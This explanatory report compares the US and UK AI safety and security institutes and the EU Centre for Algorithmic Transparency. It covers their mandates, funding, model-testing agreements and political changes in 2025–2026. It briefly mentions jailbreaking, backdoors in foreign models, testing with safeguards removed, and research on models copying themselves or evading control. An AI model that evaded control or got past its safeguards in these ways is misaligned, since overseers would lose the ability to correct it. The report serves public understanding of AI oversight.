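# Coordinating guidance on AI risk: the US and UK AI safety institutes and the EU Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

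## How the three bodies came about and the terms needed to compare them

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have a public body whose scientists and engineers examine AI systems or algorithms and advise on their risks. The US centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute and in autumn 2026 took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a unit of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

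People group the three bodies together because a few companies develop the most capable AI models and release largely the same ones on both sides of the Atlantic. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), the US centre works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. The UK's AI Security Institute deals with several of the same firms. On 5 May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft, the same day that CAISI, as the US centre was then called, announced agreements with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. A developer that releases one model in all three markets would want compatible advice on how to look for dangers and what to do about them.

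All three bodies give advice, but their audiences differ. The US centre writes guidelines for industry. The AI Security Institute describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it also works with developers. ECAT advises the Commission officials who enforce a law on online platforms and publishes research that the platforms can use.

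### The foundings of 2023 and the later names

ECAT has kept its name the longest of the three bodies. The Joint Research Centre inaugurated it in Seville on 18 April 2023, according to the European Commission's *DSA enforcement* (2023). It was created because of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law in force since November 2022. The DSA obliges the companies behind very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, from the spread of illegal content to harm to the mental health of minors. "Very large" means reaching more than 10% of the EU population, or about 45 million people, according to the European Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT)*. The Commission needed staff who could check the companies' risk reports and inspect their algorithms. On the day of the inauguration, the Commission was still reviewing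 the platforms' user numbers to decide which companies the strictest rules would cover.

The UK institute also goes back to April 2023, when the British government launched a Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is a large model that other developers can adapt to many uses.) According to Infosecurity Magazine, this became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee by letter that the prime minister had announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute launched on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. The taskforce's research team became the core of the institute, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on.

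The US announced its institute at the same summit (NIST, 2023), on 1 November according to ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023). President Biden had signed an executive order on AI earlier that week, and the new institute was to carry out part of what the order asked of the Commerce Department. The institute's first tasks included helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and giving researchers environments in which to test them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, later named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* dates the appointment to February 2024,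 about three months after the institute was announced.

| Body | Name | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ECAT | European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency | Inaugurated 18 April 2023; same name in November 2026 |
| UK institute | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 |
| UK institute | Frontier AI Taskforce | Later in 2023 |
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 |
| UK institute | AI Security Institute (AISI) | 14 February 2025 |
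| US centre | US AI Safety Institute | Announced 1 November 2023 |
| US centre | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Announced 3 June 2025 |
| US centre | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | In use by 12 October 2026 |

The British institute put "security" in its name in February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work would not change. The US centre dropped "safety" from its name four months later, through the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which Carvao (2025) dates to 3 June. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the renamed centre's main role looked "more or less the same". In documents from 2023 and 2024,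 "AISI" can mean either the British or the American body.

The American change of 2026 is mostly one of vocabulary. Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* reports that President Trump signed an order on 29 September telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". By 12 October the centre's new name had appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that outperforms people in every domain, but the order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers back to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in US law. The "SI systems" on the centre's web page in November 2026 are therefore the "AI systems" of its earlier documents, and anyone comparing them with British or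 European texts can treat the two terms as equivalent.

### Two bodies that test models and one that supports a platform law

The US centre and the UK institute both test frontier models, and both rely on developers agreeing to give them access. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among the centre's tasks. The UK government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says the institute "is not a regulator" and describes seeking access from companies that had already pledged it to the taskforce.

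Unlike the US and UK institutes, ECAT studies the algorithms that platforms use to rank, recommend and moderate content, and its work supports a law that the platforms have to obey, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *About ECAT* (2026) lists inspections and technical tests for DSA enforcement, research on the systemic risks of very large platforms and search engines, and exchange with other researchers. It does not list testing of frontier models. The two fields overlap slightly. In 2026 the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency reported a Joint Research Centre study of how young people use AI chatbots for emotional support and life advice, but that study examined users, not whether the model behind the chatbot can help plan a cyber-attack.

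The EU's counterpart to the two institutes is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under a separate law, the AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compared it with the institutes in 2024 and found that only the AI Office had regulatory powers. It says the Commission planned the office around the AI Act and later gave it the duties of a safety institute. When governments refer to "the US, UK and EU institutes", the European body they mean is normally the AI Office.

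This limits what common guidance from the US centre, the UK institute and ECAT could contain. A test for whether a model can write malicious code is of little use for inspecting a video feed, and vice versa. The three could more readily share methods, such as how to describe a risk, what evidence to ask for and how to check that a remedy worked. Guidance on the frontier models themselves needs to involve the AI Office.

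### Frontier models and how the institutes test them

A **frontier model** is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that the term is contested and settled on "the cutting edge of technological advancement in AI". The definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the class without changing. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found in its 2026 cyber tests that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. An ability that only frontier models have may therefore be free to download within months, and advice that covers only "frontier models" will miss it unless the advice is tied to a level of capability.

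An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on simulated cyber-attacks of several steps, and reported that it was the second model to complete one of them from start to finish. This result describes the model's ability under test conditions. According to the institute's founding paper of 2023, its evaluations do not set a pass mark or declare a system safe, and others decide whether to release it. A success shows that a model can complete the attack, at least in the simulation, but a failure is weaker evidence because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. British ministers had already listed the problem of evaluators underestimating a system as a subject for research.

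ECAT's technical tests are evaluations in the same broad sense, but they examine online services. In a hypothetical test, a tester might open several accounts on a video platform, give each user's age as thirteen, watch a few clips about dieting and record what the feed offers over the following week. The tester would learn how the service treats that kind of user, which depends on the platform's design choices as much as on any model.

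**Pre-deployment testing** is evaluation by an outside body before a model's public release. A developer might give the US centre access to a finished but unreleased model so that its staff can find out how much the model would help a person attack a computer network. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards or none, according to CAISI. Safeguards could make the model refuse a request and so hide the ability that the evaluators want to measure. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but this is not a count of pre-deployment tests because the centre's agreements also cover testing after release. Early testing is attractive because the developer can still change the product. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave this reason for early testing in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security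 Institute gives clearest picture yet*, where he spoke of finding vulnerabilities and fixing them before wide use.

### Finding a risk and managing it

**Risk identification** means working out what could go wrong, for whom and by what route. **Risk management** is the whole process of identifying a risk, estimating how likely and how serious it is, deciding whether to accept it, reducing it if not, and later checking whether the measures worked.

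On the hypothetical video platform, identifying the risk means discovering that the feed leads thirteen-year-olds from dieting clips to clips that praise starvation. Managing it would mean counting how many minors this reaches, changing the recommendation rules and repeating the test a few months later. For a frontier model, identification might start with a suspicion that the model could guide an amateur through making a toxin. An evaluation then provides evidence for or against that suspicion. The developer may respond by filtering certain answers or restricting access, and should then test again because filters can fail.

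In both examples, the company does most of the risk management. Public bodies can point out a risk, measure it or check the company's remedy, but they do not redesign the feed or retrain the model. Much of their influence on safety therefore comes from telling companies what to do, and how much force this has depends on the form it takes.

### Guidance, technical standards and legal duties

Take one piece of advice, that developers should test a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks before releasing it.

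As **guidance**, it would appear in a published document that explains why such tests matter and how to run them. A developer may follow, adapt or ignore it. The guidelines and best practices that NIST expects from the US centre are guidance, as are the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's publications to help platforms identify risks and choose countermeasures.

A **technical standard** is a specification that experts agree on through the formal procedure of a standards organisation. It is narrower and more exact than a guideline. A standard for testing an AI model might fix which tasks the test includes, how many attempts the model gets and what the tester has to report. Two laboratories that follow it should get results that a third party can compare. Most standards are voluntary at first. NIST describes the US centre's task as helping industry develop voluntary standards, which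 is usually slower than writing guidelines because the other parties have to agree.

A test is a **legal duty** when a law requires it and an authority can act against a company that omits it. The DSA creates such duties for very large platforms, which must identify, analyse and mitigate systemic risks and undergo an independent audit. ECAT's experts help the Commission judge whether a platform has complied, but the duty comes from the law, not from ECAT's publications.

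Documents can move from one category towards another. When a law or contract refers to a standard, the companies it covers have a new reason to follow that standard. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models falls between categories. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that follows it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Similar sentences about testing can therefore be a suggestion in an American guideline and a route to legal compliance in Europe, and comparing the wording alone would not reveal the difference.

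## The mandate of the US centre

Congress has not written the US centre's responsibilities into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026. They come from a June 2025 statement by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A later secretary could change them with another statement, and the White House can add to them, as it did in its AI Action Plan. The plan gave the centre seventeen assignments, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice of December 2025.

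### The six tasks of June 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce listed six tasks for the centre. It is to write guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. By December 2025 it was planning guidelines on making evaluations reproducible and on safely deploying AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026), that there is no standard process for testing how safely they act in the real world. He said earlier methods would check whether an agent had booked the right flight but would miss a serious mistake it made on the way.

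The centre also has a separate task of making voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, and of running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may put national security at risk. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open-ended, but "demonstrable" seems to exclude dangers that nobody can yet show in a test. For cyber risks, the centre's staff measure how well a model finds vulnerabilities and writes code to exploit them. For biology and chemistry, they test its computational skills, such as predicting and designing biological molecules.

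Two of the six tasks concern foreign technology. The centre compares American systems with those of "adversaries", tracks the adoption of foreign systems and reports on international competition. It also searches adversaries' systems for security flaws, including backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input can trigger), and for "malign foreign influence".

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is an example of this work. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the centre finished testing it on 8 July. It judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and about as capable in cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months before it. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American comparison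 models. The model seemed harder to jailbreak (to get past its safeguards with a specially written prompt) than other Chinese open-weight models. The centre added that this matters less for an open-weight model, because people who run it on their own machines can get round its safeguards in other ways.

The British cyber tests described above put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models. The American estimate for GLM-5.2 falls at the lower end of that range. Agreement on one model is limited evidence, but it suggests that the two institutes can reach compatible measurements of cyber capabilities without a formal common method.

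The centre is also supposed to coordinate evaluation across the federal government, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. To do this, it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. According to NIST, the centre has also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to support evaluation when the government buys AI.

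The centre's remaining task is to represent American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to work with NIST colleagues to ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards. Joint guidance with European bodies on how to test models is compatible with this task, but American officials might see a shared document that the EU could use to enforce the AI Act as the kind of regulation the centre has instructions to resist.

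### What changed from the 2023 mandate

The original institute also tested models and wrote guidance. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, summarises its goals as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading safety practices through guidelines and tools, and supporting coordination among the people and organisations involved. Its first assignments included standards for safety, security and testing. The six tasks of 2025 do not contain the word "safety". They use "security" instead, and add assessing rivals' systems and defending American companies against foreign rules.

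Lutnick said national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he presented the change as a break with that practice. Yet the centre stayed inside NIST, and two people whom Transformer described as familiar with its role said it kept testing frontier models as it had under President Biden. Its head of AI safety in July 2026 was Paul Christiano, who had earlier led work on model alignment at OpenAI. The centre's testing therefore seems to have changed less than its official purpose.

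NIST's consortium went through a similar change. In February 2024 NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members from companies, universities, advocacy groups and government, to develop standards. NIST has since renamed it and refocused it on "AI innovation and adoption". Six task groups work on different aspects of measurement and evaluation. Outside organisations can still help work out how to test AI, but safety is no longer the consortium's stated theme.

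### How the centre gets access to models

The centre cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first of these with the centre's predecessor in 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

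Developers often give the centre a version of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets it learn what an attacker could do after bypassing them. Testing the ordinary version as well would show how reliably the model refuses harmful requests. Specialists from other agencies may take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The centre leads unclassified evaluations, but the agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use secret knowledge of weapons or cyber operations. After the tests, the developer may improve its product.

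After the centre tests a model, every further step depends on the company's goodwill or on another part of government. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the frontier AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the centre. Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with finding none. This is suggestive, but the centre may have passed on findings that the companies did not publish or attribute.

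The use of private evaluators makes the centre's role less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent firms as a check on their safety practices. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in the Associated Press report what government testing is for if companies also hire their own evaluators. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said that outside firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Companies can also limit what private evaluators see or stop using them. But they can refuse the centre too, so their control over private evaluators is a reason to prefer government testing only if the law makes it compulsory.

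### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order on advanced AI security kept testing voluntary but aimed to give it a common procedure. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order told agencies to develop an early-access framework under which a developer can let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. The order states that this framework creates no power to require licences, preclearance or permits for new models.

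The 30 days end when the developer shares the model with its other partners, although people sometimes describe them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could get access on 30 January at the earliest. It would then have up to 30 days with the model before anyone else outside the company, and the developer could still fix problems before a wide release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could offer less.

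In August 2026, MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* cited an Axios report that the administration had met its deadline for the framework. The administration had not said publicly what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Developers other than the few firms in talks with the White House therefore could not prepare for it, and foreign institutes could not align their tests with it.

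On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to complain of an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". They pointed out that the government had used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, and that OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. In their view, unpredictable restrictions on American models would encourage customers to choose Chinese open-weight ones. They wanted Congress to set out the process in law. Their examples also show that, although the testing framework is voluntary, the government has other ways to hold back a model, and a company that declines a test may face them.

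The order left the centre's position uncertain. Some officials thought it directed a new group to do work the centre was already doing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times in June 2026. A White House memorandum on national security from the same week named security officials, but not the centre, in its section on AI threats. By July, however, Transformer was citing reports that the centre would have a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards, and in October a Reuters report carried by CNA stated that the centre had a role in the testing framework.

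### Directors, publications and a new name in 2026

The centre lost two directors within a few months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer and the Wall Street Journal linked his removal to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Chris Fall was director by 5 May and still led the centre in July. The Associated Press reported that Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and by 8 November the head of NIST was acting director.

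The centre's public work shrank in the same period. In May the Commerce Department took down the announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials had asked for the removal while they completed the June order, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. There is no sign that the agreements themselves ended. In June administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The centre continued to test models internally.

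The halt was only partial, as NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, more than a month after the instruction was first reported. The model was Chinese and anyone could download it, so the assessment revealed little about unreleased American technology and served the administration's interest in comparing the two countries. An exception for foreign models would explain why it was published, but no official has confirmed one. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

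The centre has also continued to publish guidance. By 15 November NIST was listing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which the centre issued under its newest name and so no earlier than the end of September. The Associated Press statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The gap is in assessments of American frontier models. This is serious for anyone hoping for common guidance, because other governments can read the centre's advice on method but cannot see what the centre finds when it applies its methods to the most capable models.

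The exact date the centre became CAISSI is unclear. NIST's general topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), already had its new title when NIST last modified it on 30 September 2026, the day after the president's order on vocabulary. The press was using the centre's new name by 12 October, so the centre was probably renamed in those two weeks.

The centre's mandate did not change with its name. Its page at NIST still listed the same six tasks in November 2026. Apart from changes in vocabulary, the only notable difference was that the 2025 version named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the centre's partner on standards, while the later version referred to "NIST staff".

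### Money and staff

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Press comparisons with the UK institute use different figures for the US budget. The Associated Press used the $10 million and found that the centre had about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer also counted half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spreading over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government IT. This brought the centre's total for the year to about $15 million, and Transformer concluded that the UK institute had almost six times as much.

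The two ratios imply similar British budgets of $80 million (eight times $10 million) and $90 million (six times $15 million). The ratios differ mainly because only one counts the loan. Counting it makes sense when asking what the centre can spend this year, but the loan is not a lasting increase in funding.

Transformer also put the UK institute's staff at more than three times the size of the centre's. Money is part of the reason. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to be able to hire them for "tours of duty", limited periods of public service, and agreed that it needed more resources.

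### Bills to put the centre into law

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give the centre, or government testing more generally, a basis in statute.

| Bill | Status when last reported | What it would do for the centre | What it would require of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, apparently the AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved unanimously by the House science committee in June 2026 | Establish it in law with $20 million a year; commission a study on moving it out of NIST | Little change from the present voluntary system |
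| Great American AI Act | Draft, not yet introduced in July 2026 | Authorise $100 million; move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department; have it license and oversee private auditors | Have a licensed auditor, with no duty to follow the auditor's recommendations |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November 2026 | Have the Commerce Department write regulations, with the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewing models | Give the NSA access before release and, in general, carry out its recommendations |

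H.R. 9363 is the most modest of the three and had advanced furthest by July. It would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, and that security might help it recruit staff. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reported that he proposed this sum in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources attributed the lower figure to a House rule that limited the bill to $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum.

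The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler, would make a much larger change. Companies would have to submit their models for testing, which the centre has never been able to make them do. According to MeriTalk, the centre's parent department would write the rules, but the NSA would do the testing. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Foreign partners might find it harder to learn the results from the NSA, an intelligence agency, than from a civilian laboratory.

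### The move towards the White House

On 12 October 2026 CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. Four weeks after the CNA article, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and neither describes a formal transfer of the centre, which remained part of the Commerce Department.

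Critics fear that political officials will now influence technical findings. They told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute results in areas as serious as cybersecurity and biological weapons to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued more broadly that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

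Supporters of the move expect it to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. The events of the spring and summer lend this some support, as they suggest that an independent agency can be ignored when it advises from a distance. The centre had apparently tested at least one of Anthropic's models only days before the administration restricted them, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision.

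The evidence so far supports the fear of secrecy more than the hope of extra money. Cairncross, one of the two officials to whom the centre's leaders would report, was among those who told it to stop publishing assessments. Kratsios has spoken in favour of more resources, but Congress sets the appropriation, which had not risen by the time he testified. The case for greater influence is harder to judge because the relevant advice is private. OpenAI argued in June for strengthening the centre rather than reducing its role. Analysts quoted in the Hindustan Times report thought that companies might change their release plans if they expected national-security officials to delay their models, so a developer's preference for a civilian tester is partly self-interested. But foreign governments have reason to share that preference, since a civilian agency could publish its findings and discuss them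 with researchers outside the government.

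## The mandate of the UK institute

In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where it was a directorate, to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was dividing DSIT's work among other departments. Many documents, including pages on the institute's own website, still describe it as part of DSIT.

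The institute is neither a regulator nor a separate public body, and no statute sets out its duties. DSIT (2026) published a statement of who was accountable for the department's spending eight days before the reorganisation that moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The statement lists bodies outside the core department, such as the communications regulator Ofcom, but not the institute. The department's most senior official was therefore accountable to Parliament for the institute's money, and ministers were accountable for its policy. The same presumably holds in the Cabinet Office, where Kanishka Narayan is the AI minister. Ministers can change such a unit without legislation, as they did when they renamed the institute in February 2025 and moved it seventeen months later.

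The AI Security Institute's stated mission is to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI, but it also develops and tests mitigations. In the founding paper of 2023, the UK government explained why a public body should do this work. Developers test their own models, but to no common standard, and some evaluations need very sensitive knowledge about national security. For example, a company may be able to check whether its model explains a published laboratory method without knowing which missing detail would be most useful to a weapons programme.

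### What the change from "safety" to "security" altered

Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, that the name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that DSIT also set up a team on criminal misuse inside the institute.

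In its announcement, the government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A recruitment tool that marks down women's applications is therefore outside its main focus, even if it does serious harm.

The AI Security Institute's programme is broader than the word "security" suggests, and it still covers the risk that people lose control of an AI system. In a statement published by UK Parliament, a minister cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* on the possibility that risks will come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and said the institute would be critical to dealing with this. In June 2026 the institute's listed research areas still included alignment (whether systems behave as their makers intend), ways of controlling systems that are not fully aligned, and the ability of models to copy themselves or evade control.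 The list also included AI's influence on people's opinions and society's resilience as AI spreads. The institute has published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people.

### How test results become advice

By the end of March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute's pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute reports its findings to the developer, so much of its most specific advice goes privately to one company about one product. Other developers learn of it only if someone publishes it.

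The institute publishes some results, including evaluations of American models, while the US centre has been under instructions since June to stop releasing its own assessments. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of tests in fields such as cyber, chemistry and biology. Such a summary helps a government see the overall trend, but a security team deciding what to repair first needs results for particular models and tasks.

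The institute's cyber-attack simulations come closer to meeting that need. In these tests, a model tries to break into and move through a simulated computer network. The simulation on which the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026 has 32 steps. Dividing an attack into steps lets evaluators record how far a model gets as well as whether it finishes. A model that fails after completing twenty steps can't yet carry out the attack alone, but it could save a human attacker a great deal of work. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a whole simulated attack of this kind.

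A hospital's head of IT who reads such a result can conclude that an attacker may soon need less skill to link the stages of an attack, and bring forward repairs planned for next year. She cannot infer that the model would get into her own network, which runs different software and may have staff who would notice an intruder.

The AI Security Institute reports that open-weight models most recently lagged closed models in cyber tests by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap shrinks no further, defenders have perhaps half a year before attackers can download a model similar in ability to today's closed models.

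Besides sharing results, the institute provides Inspect, its open-source software for building and running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including in the US. Shared software is a practical form of common guidance because evaluators can rerun each other's tests and find out why their results differ. They still have to decide which tests to run and what score should cause concern. With more than £15 million for research grants, the institute can also fund outside research on problems such as safeguards.

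Its advice to ministers has become more prominent since the reorganisation. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would leave these full-time posts but stay on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to a new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office. In the week of 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He told MPs that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement. The institute is also to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

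Transformer reported in July that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, and feeds its findings into regulation. The institute's evidence can therefore inform advice to organisations that never deal with an AI developer. The break-up of DSIT may complicate this work, since AI policy and cyber policy now belong to different departments. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Magazine UK that this raises the question of whether the two can remain coordinated, given how closely the institute and the NCSC need to work together.

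### Money and staff

In June 2026, the institute put its funding at £66 million per financial year. DSIT's annual report lists £240 million for it in the research and development budget for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. Neither document explains the difference, but the institute may also receive money from outside that budget. At the exchange rate used in Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*, the annual figures are about $88 million and $80 million, in line with the American press comparisons.

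In October the government promised a further £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money covers the same four years, it would raise average annual funding by £30 million, or 50%.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the UK's public AI computing programme, in which the government is investing over £1.5 billion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider it good at attracting technical specialists even though it pays less than private companies. These resources let it do substantial research of its own, but more funding would not give it access to unreleased models that developers have decided not to share.

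### Access that depends on goodwill

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, though this seemed to matter little in its first years. When the institute's name changed in 2025, Anthropic promised to keep working closely with it on evaluating AI capabilities, in a statement included in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had the model. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

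Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior American official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", whereas Bloomberg called it a change of policy. Both descriptions could be true if American agencies had always reviewed models first but had not previously asked companies to withhold them from the institute in the meantime.

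On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of those under evaluation, but did not list them all. It is unclear whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

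Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. For Mythos 5.1 alone, the institute had waited almost six weeks by the time of the announcement.

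### The argument over legal powers

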